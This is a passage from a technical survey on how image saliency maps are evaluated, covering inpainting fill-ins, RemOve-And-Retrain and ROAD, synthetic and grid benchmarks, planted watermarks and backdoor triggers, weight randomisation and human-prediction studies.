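Realistic fill-ins can help, but they don't automatically solve the problem. In an example from *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026), LIME misses the band-aid in a photograph labelled "band-aid" with each of eight simple replacement colours. The paper's method, LILI, does find it. LILI fills LIME's hidden superpixels using LaMa, a network trained to paint in missing parts of photographs.

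In another photograph, however, removing the superpixel that covered three rose hips left thin strips of red around the hole, and LaMa used those strips to paint the rose hips back in. LILI therefore expands each hole by a few pixels. When the hole was expanded by 8 pixels, the rose hips disappeared and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's features for real and altered photographs and is lower when the two are more alike. LIME's usual flat colours scored 30.5, LILI scored 6.7, and DeepFill, an older inpainting network, scored 56.5. A generative model can therefore produce less realistic images than a flat colour does.

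It is less certain that the maps improved. On 100 photographs, LIME's average score was −1.63, while LILI's was −1.82 with holes expanded by 3 pixels but only −1.69 with 8 (lower is better). This measure crops the photograph to the highlighted area and checks whether the classifier still finds the label there. A small highlight scores well if it is enough for the classifier to find the label, but the measure doesn't test whether each region has the right score.

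LILI also takes about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with 4 for LIME, and its rankings varied slightly more between runs. One reason for the variation may be that LaMa fills a hole differently depending on which other regions are missing. If an object covers two superpixels, LaMa may restore a hidden half from the visible one and remove the object only when both halves are hidden.

### Retraining after removal

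A tester can train a new network on altered images instead of making them resemble the original training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this approach as RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. They compute a saliency map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring share of pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered training images. The lower the new network's accuracy on the altered test images, the better the map.

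Training a new network on the altered images greatly reduces the measured drop in accuracy. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on such images reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and most of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on images like these.

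Hooker and colleagues also tested an inverted ranking on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. The ranking put those four last, so removing features in its order should not reduce accuracy until only those four remain. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until 75 per cent of the features had been removed.

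On photographs, the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels, and ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. The experiments took a lot of computation, with 540 altered datasets and five new networks trained on each.

### Whether a retrained network speaks for the original

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test isn't the one that produced the maps. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. But the new network can learn to use evidence that the original ignored.

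*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) describes an extreme case with two pixels. The label always equals the first pixel, and the second is a coin flip. If a faulty classifier relies on the second pixel, a correct map marks that pixel and ROAR removes it. The retrained network can then predict the label perfectly from the first pixel. ROAR therefore gives the correct map the worst possible result, and it gives the best result to a map that always marks the first pixel, whatever the classifier does.

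The same would happen to the classifier that uses the lawn to recognise dogs. A faithful map marks the lawn, and a network trained on photographs without lawns can learn to recognise the dogs. ROAR is a reasonable test of which pixels contain information about the label, but someone looking for a shortcut in an existing network needs to know which pixels that network used.

Retraining on a fixed set of random removals is less risky, because the removals don't depend on any map. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out at random, their four LIME maps became distinguishable and the network's own map ranked best. But they too describe the retrained network as a surrogate, whose results may not hold for the original. The transformer behaved much the same with and without such training, so they could test the original transformer directly.

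### Information in the shape of the hole

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the pattern of removed pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network only on black-and-white masks showing which pixels of CIFAR-10 images various saliency maps had selected. Its accuracy reached almost 80 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images.

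They describe this leak with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $C$ is the label, $M$ is the mask and $x'$ is the altered image, then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left-hand side governs how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third offsets the second if the mask is hard to work out from the altered image. When the fill-in is a single colour, the holes are easy to see, so the third term is close to zero and the information in the mask counts in full. A good map that traces a dog's outline then leaves a dog-shaped hole, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a worse ROAR score.

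Their remedy, *noisy linear imputation*, makes the removed regions harder to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the diagonal ones 1/12. If some neighbours are also missing, the method solves for all the missing pixels together. The correlation between rankings from the two removal orders rose from −0.01 with a fixed fill colour to 0.61 with noisy linear imputation.

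The new fill-in also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. The version without retraining, called ROAD (RemOve And Debias), took 33 seconds to evaluate one method on CIFAR-10, while ROAR took over an hour. ROAD also uses the original network instead of a retrained surrogate.

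Rong and colleagues, however, removed individually ranked pixels rather than superpixels or patches. Averaging neighbours works well for scattered pixels, but across a large hole it produces a smooth blend of the colours at the edge, without a photograph's texture. A whole superpixel filled this way might be easy to spot, and its shape could still reveal the object.

### The advantage of solid blocks

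Coarse maps also do better on ROAR and ROAD for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. Song and colleagues removed parts of bird photographs in two ways that did not depend on the classifier, and retrained a network each time. The table shows the retrained network's accuracy in per cent.

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
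| One random rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

ROAR scores a random rectangle as a far better explanation than random pixels. Ordinary deletion has the opposite bias, since removing scattered pixels usually disrupts the classifier more than removing a block. A network that hasn't been retrained fails on a photograph full of specks. A retrained one can learn to ignore the specks, but it can't recover a missing block from the rest of the picture. The same coarse map can therefore score worse than random pixels on deletion and much better on ROAR.

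Song and colleagues then altered finished maps without using the classifier, either by blurring them slightly or by replacing each pixel's score with the highest score in a 3×3 window. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels, blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. The window method improved the ROAR result in 74 and the ROAD result in 76. Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, showed no clear pattern.

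*Total variation* measures how speckled a mask is by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the differences in ROAR accuracy between methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had earlier reported a similar effect with InputIBA, the method it introduces, which produces detailed maps. InputIBA did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on ROAR, and smoothing the maps removed most of the difference.

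Song and colleagues use the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, to prove that such steps cannot add information about the classifier. A better ROAR score therefore doesn't prove that a map contains more of this information. A blurred map can still be more accurate. If the errors of neighbouring pixels cancel, blurring produces better estimates from the same information, as averaging over noisy inputs did in the example with the rippling score. The experiments can't separate this real benefit from the advantage of solid shapes, but the random rectangles show that shape alone can improve the score by tens of percentage points.

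This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. That difference may explain part of the two methods' lead.

### Training with one missing patch

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) avoid most of these problems by dividing each photograph into 16 square patches and hiding only one at a time. Their *in-domain single deletion score* is the rank correlation between each patch's total attribution and the drop in the class score when that patch is hidden, averaged over all images.

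Before the test, the existing network trains for 30 more rounds with one random patch blanked out in half of the images, so that its training data includes holes of this kind. The choice of patch doesn't depend on the image or the label, so its position can't reveal the class. Every method's maps are computed from this network and tested on it, so the maps describe the same network that the test measures.

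The score is therefore valid for the adjusted network, so it matters how closely that network resembles the original. The ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent after the adjustment. The probabilities the two versions assigned to the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The two versions' Grad-CAM maps were also much more alike than those of the ResNet-50 and the VGG-16.

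This is good evidence that the networks behave similarly on the whole, although an entirely different architecture is a lenient standard of comparison. Because the result is an average, the two versions may still treat a particular photograph differently, so an auditor investigating a single mistake should check that the adjusted network still makes it.

The adjustment took about seven hours for a ResNet-50, far less than ROAR needs. With it, the results hardly depended on what replaced the removed regions. The ranking of methods for blank patches had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking for random noise and 0.96 with the ranking for a blur.

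For coarse maps, the main limitation is that the test does not measure how attribution is distributed within a patch. On a 224×224 photograph, each patch is 56×56 pixels. Averaging a map within patches leaves its score unchanged, so the test can detect errors in a coarse map only if they move attribution between patches. Smaller patches help up to a point, but with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to compare well. Superpixels are not an option because their shapes depend on the image and could reveal the class again.

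Even with 16 patches, no general-purpose method scored above 0.25 on the ResNet-50. BagNet-33, a network built to add up evidence from small patches, reached 0.797, so high scores are possible when the network is simple enough.

The studies disagree about smoothing. Hesse and colleagues found that SmoothGrad lowered the score of every method they combined it with, which matches the ROAR results. Rong and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10 when they used their neighbour-based fill-in. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad was then the best of four variants, whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first. With a fixed fill colour, it was still the best when the least important pixels were removed first, but the worst when the most important were. The fill-in may not explain the whole disagreement between the studies, because their datasets and removed areas also differ.

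### Choosing the settings

The set-ups produce so many different rankings that someone who wants a particular method to win can probably find one in which it does. Blücher and colleagues raise this possibility. A study can also favour a method unintentionally, because most studies use a single set-up.

A map can gain an advantage if it is computed with the same fill-in that the test uses. On a test with the cv2 fill-in and 25 regions, Shapley values had a symmetric relevance gain of 0.47 when computed with cv2 and 0.40 when computed with the mean colour. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the best of the pixel-level methods, had 0.35. Shapley values scored higher than it with either fill-in, but the 0.07 difference between the two fill-ins was larger than the 0.05 difference between the mean-colour version and layer-wise relevance propagation.

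The number of regions can also affect the result. Methods like Grad-CAM did slightly better on Hesse and colleagues' test when it used fewer patches, possibly because their maps are coarse. The treatment of negative scores can matter too. Absolute values did better than signed ones when Hesse and colleagues computed each map once and then deleted patches step by step, but the signed versions of Integrated Gradients did better when they recomputed the map after every step.

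The proposed remedies mostly involve reporting more. Blücher and colleagues recommend the symmetric relevance gain, which allows a fill-in that takes little compute, such as cv2, whereas removing only the most important regions first would require diffusion. Song and colleagues ask researchers to report the maps' total variation with any ROAR score, so readers can see whether the best-scoring maps are simply the smoothest. Hesse and colleagues favour using several tests, since each measures a slightly different property.

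For ROAR, as for deletion, the random control for a coarse map should consist of blocks. If removing the top 30 per cent of a coarse map's pixels from the bird photographs lowered the retrained network's accuracy to 50 per cent, the map would do almost 23 points better than random pixels but 6 points worse than a random rectangle.

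## Tests in which the right answer is known

Removal tests are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows in advance which pixels an ordinary classifier uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating cases where they know the answer. They draw images in which only certain pixels can reveal the class, cut the connections between part of an image and an output, or train a network to respond to a mark they added to the images. Each design establishes the answer only at a particular scale, such as a bird's wing or a quarter of the picture, so it can't detect errors at finer scales.

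### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth rendered cartoon birds of 50 invented species, each defined by its combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A program draws each scene, so it can draw the same bird without its beak and leave no hole or outline. The training images also include birds with missing parts, which avoids the missingness bias that black patches cause.

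To judge a saliency map, Hesse and colleagues add up its attributions within each part and compare these totals with what happens when the part disappears. They report three scores from 0 to 1:

- *Correctness* is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation between the parts' totals and the drops in the class score. A value of 0.5 means no relationship.
- *Completeness* is high if the parts that the map marks as important are enough to preserve the label and removing them changes it. Marking parts or background objects that hardly affect the class score lowers it.
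- *Contrastivity* uses two other species that each share two parts with the bird. The map for each species should favour the parts that belong to it, and guessing gives 0.5.

The table shows the first two scores for two fine-grained methods and three coarse ones. Hesse and colleagues treated LIME's output as a binary mask, so LIME has no correctness score.

| Method | Completeness: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Correctness: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
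|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.90 | – | – | – |

Grad-CAM and RISE were less complete than Integrated Gradients on all three networks. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse methods locate small parts poorly. On VGG16, however, Grad-CAM's problem was that it marked more things that didn't matter than Integrated Gradients did. The parts it marked preserved the label in 97 per cent of images, compared with 92 per cent for Integrated Gradients. LIME was about as complete as Integrated Gradients.

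The coarse methods scored higher on correctness on two of the three networks. Grad-CAM's 0.75 on VGG16 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.50, and the 0.67 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to 0.34. On ResNet-50, the differences between these methods are barely larger than the changes of up to 0.03 that Hesse and colleagues saw after retraining a network. Input×Gradient was close to 0.5 throughout, even though it gives every pixel a separate score, so fine detail clearly doesn't guarantee that a map ranks the parts correctly.

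Differences in part size could explain some of the coarse methods' success. A flat map would be a useful control, because it would give the largest total to the largest part and so would do well if large parts also mattered most to the network. As in the earlier test with 16 patches per photograph, losing detail within a part doesn't change the result.

The failure on contrastivity was more serious. Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on VGG16 but 0.48 on the vision transformer, no better than guessing which parts belong to which species.

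### Shapes with exact outlines

Other synthetic datasets define the right answer pixel by pixel. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses 64×64 images in which a block shape on a noisy background determines the class, as well as brain scans with artificial lesions. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All the classes have the same mix of backgrounds, and the networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy, so they must have relied on the shapes. Some shapes are very small, to challenge blurry maps.

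Domeniconi and colleagues compare a map $L$ with the shape's outline mask $L_{GT}$ by cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(L,L_{GT}) = \frac{L\cdot L_{GT}}{\|L\|\,\|L_{GT}\|}.$$

The mask shows where the evidence is, but not which of those pixels the network uses. Suppose a network recognises a filled 20×20 square entirely by its border. A map that correctly marks the 76 border pixels has a similarity of 0.44 to the mask. A map that marks a whole 32×32 cell containing the square scores 0.63, although most of that cell is background. With an 8×8 square in the same cell, the coarse map's score falls to 0.25. The measure therefore gives coarse maps low scores for small shapes, but for larger shapes it can score them higher than a more faithful map.

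The main purpose of the dataset was to check measures that don't need a known answer. One of these, Average Drop, multiplies the image by the map and records how much confidence the network loses. It gives a perfect score to a map that highlights everything, and it agreed least with the cosine similarity. ROAD agreed more, and a combined measure called ARCC agreed most. But one part of ARCC rewards maps that highlight little of the image, and cosine similarity penalises maps that spread beyond a small shape. Some of their agreement may arise because both give higher scores to maps that highlight a small area.

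*ShapBPT* goes further and replaces the network with a formula. The score is the share of an object's pixels that are visible,

$$\nu(S)=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|},$$

where $S$ is the visible set and $G$ is the object. Every object pixel contributes exactly $1/|G|$, and there are no interactions. On 574 photographs, regions that followed the image content gave better maps than rectangular ones for every computing budget. This isolates the cost of badly placed boundaries. But the formula depends on the object's outline by definition, so it favours regions that follow objects more than a real classifier might.

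### Grids of photographs

Grids of real photographs, like those Rao and colleagues used to test blurred maps, need no artificial scenes. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) used grids with two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. They use the term "precision" for the usual measure, the share of positive attribution that falls on the target-class photographs.

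Fresz and colleagues also counted negative attribution. Suppose a map puts 6 units of positive and 6 units of negative attribution on the right photographs, and 2 units of positive attribution on the others. Its precision is 75 per cent, but its sensitivity, the positive share of the attribution on the right photographs, is 50 per cent. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so only precision can be calculated for it.

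These measures assume that evidence for a class appears only in photographs of that class. But an ordinary network processes the whole grid and can find evidence in any of the photographs. In an example from *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, the grid contains two dogs of different breeds in opposite corners. Covering the second dog changes the score for the first dog's breed, because the two breeds share features. A map that highlights both dogs is therefore faithful to the network, but the test counts the highlighting on the second dog as an error.

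This is why Rao and colleagues also used a test, called *DiFull*, in which the photographs could not affect each other's outputs because each passed through the convolutional layers separately. In their *DiPart* test, which is closer to an ordinary network, the convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each output uses only the feature-map cells corresponding to its own photograph. Some of those cells also respond to pixels just across the border. The two tests gave similar results.

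The grids for these tests include two photographs of the same class, only one of which can affect the output being explained. Grad-CAM highlighted both. Suppose a feature map has a value of 1 at each of two butterflies, and the gradient is 0.4 at the butterfly that can affect the output and 0 at the other. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.2 and multiplies the whole feature map by 0.2, so both butterflies get 0.2. Multiplying each position by its own gradient would give 0.4 and 0.

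Low resolution did not cause this error. Layer-CAM, which multiplies position by position, didn't have the problem. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient were also nearly perfect on DiFull when Rao and colleagues computed them at the same deep layer as Grad-CAM, on an equally coarse grid. The little attribution that crossed the borders came from enlarging the maps, which spread it much as blurring had.

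The deep-layer maps also did better than pixel maps in the ordinary grid, but they explain only the last steps of the network and treat everything before the layer they use as fixed preprocessing. Explaining those last steps is easier than tracing an output back to individual pixels.

Methods that hide regions gave mixed results. Occlusion did well because covering a disconnected photograph cannot change the output. RISE did worse because it hides many places at once. A pixel in a disconnected photograph gets credit whenever the random masks happen to reveal or hide it together with important pixels elsewhere, and 1,000 masks were not enough to average this out.

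DiFull can prove a map wrong but not right, because a map that colours the correct photograph evenly gets a perfect score whether the network used the butterfly or the leaf beneath it.

### Planted marks

Planting a mark in the images can test for smaller errors. The usual design adds a mark to the training images of one class and then checks whether the network's maps highlight it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, show why this design needs a control. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80 per cent of the dog images and 20 per cent of the cat images had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each class had it, and in the third, no image did.

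The first network used the watermark. Its AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. The second network scored about 0.89 either way. Yet in both networks, five pixel-level attribution methods gave the watermark roughly twice the average attribution of the whole image. The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, while whether the network had learned to associate it with dogs explained only 2 or 3 per cent.

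An edge filter that never uses the network gave similar results. Highlighting a planted mark is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful, unless the map highlights the mark less for a network that ignores it.

The third network's maps highlighted the watermark most. Clark and colleagues interpret this as further evidence that attributions follow conspicuous features of the image. But some of the attribution was probably correct, because watermarks did affect that network's output, lowering its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.85 when they appeared mostly on dogs. The comparison between the first two networks is more convincing.

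Clark and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM or region-based methods. They also took the absolute values of the scores, so positive and negative scores within the watermark could not cancel. Averaging signed scores over the watermark might distinguish between the networks better.

A *backdoor* creates a stronger dependence. Someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained network then predicts that class whenever the trigger appears. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) used such networks to test nine methods. They replaced the pixels that a map scored highest with the same pixels from the photograph before the trigger was added, and checked whether the network went back to the original label.

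This solves much of the fill-in problem, because the replacement is the real photograph. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) similarly replaces regions of an image with pixels from its paired source image.

Gradient methods and versions of Integrated Gradients generally did better than Grad-CAM and a related method, FullGrad. Multiplying Grad-CAM by a pixel-level gradient map improved it considerably. Grad-CAM was competitive when the triggers were invisible and varied from image to image.

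Yang and colleagues also measured *trigger recall*, the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the map's highest-scoring pixels. A coarse map is almost certain to score poorly when the number of selected pixels equals the size of the trigger. Suppose a trigger of 502 pixels lies inside one 1,024-pixel Grad-CAM cell, and the map ranks that cell first. A random selection of 502 pixels from the cell contains only 49 per cent of the trigger on average.

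But some of Grad-CAM's errors are real. *MISA* (2021), which uses attributions to detect triggers, had a much lower detection rate with Grad-CAM. In one image, the pixels with Grad-CAM values above 0.8 missed the main part of the trigger and included clean parts of the image. In *What Do You See?* (2020), Grad-CAM's overlap with the trigger was on average 39 per cent lower than that of two guided gradient methods.

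LIME did much better in the same study. Replacing the areas it highlighted restored the correct label more often than replacing those highlighted by any of the other six methods, particularly when the trigger was small. A region map can therefore find a mark much smaller than its regions, depending on how the method scores them.

### How small a mark can be

Suppose a region of 400 pixels contains a 4-pixel mark that raises the class score by 1, and the other 396 pixels have no effect. Accurate attributions are 0.25 for each pixel of the mark and 0 elsewhere. Averaging over the region gives every pixel 0.0025, which is a hundredth of the accurate value for the mark's pixels. The region's total is still 1, which equals the drop in class score when the whole region is removed.

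The two ways of scoring a region can give different results when the pixel scores are imperfect. The table shows results as three complications are added, one at a time. The numbers after "±" are standard deviations.

| Situation | Score of each mark pixel | Region's mean | Region's total | Drop when the region is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent noise in every pixel score | 0.25 ± 0.05 | 0.0025 ± 0.0025 | 1 ± 1 | 1 |
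| Other pixels lower the class score by 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.00025 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Raw gradient, any one mark pixel is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Noise is the most common of these problems. In the second row, each pixel of the mark is five standard deviations above zero, but the region's total is only one standard deviation above zero. A 224×224 photograph has about 125 regions of this size. If the others contain only noise, about 30 of them will score higher than the region with the mark. In the pixel map, only about 10 of the 50,172 pixels outside the mark will score higher than a given pixel of the mark.

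This gives a rough rule for how small a mark can be. If a mark spreads an effect $T$ evenly over $m$ pixels in a region of $n$ pixels, and each pixel score has noise $s$, then

$$\text{one mark pixel: } \frac{T}{ms}, \qquad \text{region total: } \frac{T}{s\sqrt n}$$

standard deviations above zero. Averaging makes the mark stand out more only if $m$ is greater than $\sqrt n$. The limit is 20 pixels for a region of 400, and 5 to 7 pixels for the small superpixels that Gong and colleagues recommend. Real noise is partly shared between neighbouring pixels, which averages out less and raises the limit.

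Removing the region avoids noise in the pixel scores but adds errors from the fill-in. If hiding an irrelevant region can change the class score by 0.5, a mark that changes it by 1 still stands out, but one that changes it by 0.2 doesn't. Removal also can't reveal a mark if the rest of the region cancels its effect, as in the third row. Smaller regions could separate the two effects, unless they also split the mark, as probably happened to the identification codes on scanned pages.

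### From planted evidence to natural images

A planted mark is usually compact, and the network needs nothing else to choose the label. Evidence in an ordinary photograph tends to be spread out and redundant, and its parts often matter in combination. A coarse map that misses a 4-pixel trigger may still correctly show how a network recognises a dog from its head, legs and fur. A map that finds a cartoon bird's wing may fail on a real bird whose wing blends into the leaves.

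Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their birds don't represent natural images. They tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, but the results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore these additions. That is reassuring about the results for the birds, but in natural photographs the background often helps to identify the object.

The results don't even carry over reliably between networks tested on the same birds. Averaged over the three *FunnyBirds* scores, Grad-CAM scored 0.86 on VGG16, 0.69 on ResNet-50 and 0.66 on the vision transformer. It was slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients on VGG16 but well behind on the other two. A good result on planted evidence therefore mainly applies to similar evidence and the same kind of network. A failure is more likely to carry over when its cause is part of the method, like the averaged gradients in Grad-CAM.

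### Scrambling the weights

Weight randomisation works with ordinary photographs and needs no planted evidence. It replaces some or all of a trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputes the map. If the map stays the same although the network now behaves differently, the map can't reflect what the network learned.

Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of a ResNet-50 and measured the rank correlation between the maps before and after. They fitted the square-removal map to predict the effect of removing squares.

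| Scores compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | Square-removal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Absolute | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

With signed scores, all the maps changed a lot, and smoothing made them change slightly more. With absolute scores, the gradient maps stayed fairly similar, and smoothing made them even more similar. The square-removal map changed most, which is consistent with its low infidelity and shows that a map fitted to large perturbations can still depend strongly on the weights.

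Some of the high correlations are correct. Randomising only the last layer leaves the features computed by the earlier layers unchanged. If those features respond only to the dog, any random combination of them also depends only on the dog. Faithful maps of the original and randomised networks would then highlight the same pixels, though often with different signs. Randomising every layer would be a stronger test.

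Smoothness can also raise the correlation by itself. Suppose two maps share a pattern unrelated to the trained weights, such as a tendency to highlight the centre. If the pattern has variance 1 and each map also has independent noise with variance 4, the correlation between the maps is 1/(1+4), or 0.20. Averaging over regions of 25 pixels reduces the noise variance to 0.16 and leaves a broad pattern almost unchanged, so the correlation rises to 0.86, although the averaging added no information about either network.

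A coarse map needs a baseline of the same coarseness. One option is to randomise two networks separately, coarsen their maps in the same way and measure how similar the two maps are. If the trained network's map is at least as similar to a random network's map as the two random networks' maps are to each other, the test provides no evidence that training affected the trained network's map.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* randomised the last stage and the classification layer of its network, and the coarse Grad-CAM maps changed from a highlight on the hand to a nearly uniform field. The highlight must therefore have come from the trained weights, not just from edges in the photograph. But each cell covers 16×16 pixels, so the maps can't show which finger the network used.

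## Whether coarser maps help people predict the model

People usually make a saliency map coarser to make it easier to read. Losing some detail is worthwhile if the coarser map helps people understand the classifier, and a direct test is to ask them to predict what the classifier will do. Such studies take time and money, so many researchers instead compute a number from the map or ask people which map they like.

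### Measuring simplicity without people

*Entropy* measures how widely a map spreads its scores. If $p_i$ is pixel $i$'s share of the total absolute attribution, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

which is low when a few pixels have most of the attribution. *Sparsity* is the same idea in reverse, and a common measure of it is the Gini index,

$$G = 1-\frac{2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{a_{(k)}}{\sum_j a_{(j)}}\Big(n-k+\tfrac12\Big),$$

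where $a_{(1)},\dots,a_{(n)}$ are the absolute scores from smallest to largest. It is 0 for a flat map and close to 1 when a single pixel has all the attribution. A third measure counts how many pixels or regions a reader needs to look at.

The table shows these measures for three maps of the same eight pixels. The blurred map gives each pixel half its own score plus a quarter of each neighbour's, and the region map averages the scores in pairs. Total variation measures smoothness.

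| | Pixel map | Blurred map | Region map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 | 2, 4, 2, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0 | 4, 4, 0, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| Total variation (lower is smoother) | 32 | 14 | 12 |
| Entropy in bits (lower is simpler) | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Number needed to cover all the attribution | 2 pixels | 6 pixels | 2 regions |

Blurring makes the map much smoother but only half as sparse, so it becomes simpler by the first measure and less simple by the second. The region map's entropy is 2 bits if each pixel counts as one item and 1 bit if each region does. The 1-bit figure is probably closer to what a reader takes in, since two blocks look like two things.

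Smoothing the network instead of the map can avoid this conflict. On CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues measured a Gini index of 0.49 for gradient maps from an ordinary network and 0.68 after adversarial training. Adding their blurring block to the adversarially trained network left the index nearly unchanged at 0.67.

None of the measures in the table uses the classifier, so a single bright block in a random place would count as very simple. Counting how many regions must stay visible to preserve the label does use the classifier, but the result depends on what replaces the hidden regions. Trędowicz and colleagues used a blur to search for their small masks. On ten images, the class probability averaged 0.934 with that blur and 0.682 with a grey fill-in. For a photograph of a spaniel, switching from blur to grey lowered it from 0.932 to 0.341.

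### The picture or the caption

Yeh and colleagues asked people a question with a known answer. They made images with a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one network on images whose captions always matched the photographs, and it learned to rely on the photograph. For the other network, they replaced the photograph with a random one 60 per cent of the time, so it learned to rely on the caption. Each network classified more than 95 per cent of its test images correctly, but only about 50 per cent when it was shown only the part it ignored.

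Sixteen people then saw images with the network's prediction and a saliency map, and had to decide which half the network used. Each person judged both networks with each of four kinds of map, which gives 32 answers per kind.

| Map | Infidelity | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 | 15 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 0.50 | 16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 | 17 |
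| Map optimised for the two halves | 0.00 | 0.88 | 28 |

Guessing would give 0.50, so the first three maps did not help people predict the model. Smoothing the gradient led to one more correct answer, which is not evidence of an improvement.

The fourth map minimises infidelity for a test that removes either the left or the right half of the image. That test measures only the effect of losing each half, and people had to choose between the same two halves, so the map's scale matched the question. The map could not have shown which word of the caption mattered, or whether the network recognised the bird by its beak. The experiment therefore supports matching a map's scale to the question more than it supports using coarser maps in general.

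A useful control would have been to show people the total Integrated Gradients score for each half. That map would be just as coarse, so the results would show how much of the improvement came from coarseness and how much from measuring the effect of removing each half.

The experiment followed an earlier one in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), in which 50 people judged which of two concepts mattered more to a network. With saliency maps, they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

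### Learning to predict a classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger study, with 1,150 online participants. Each person studied five images with the classifier's predictions and one kind of saliency map, then predicted the classifier's output on seven new images without maps. They did this three times. Because people could not read the answer off a map during the test, they had to learn something general about the classifier.

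About 30 people trained with each kind of map on each of three tasks. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another distinguished two families of leaves that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The *utility* of a map is people's average accuracy after training with it, divided by the average accuracy of people who trained without maps.

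| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
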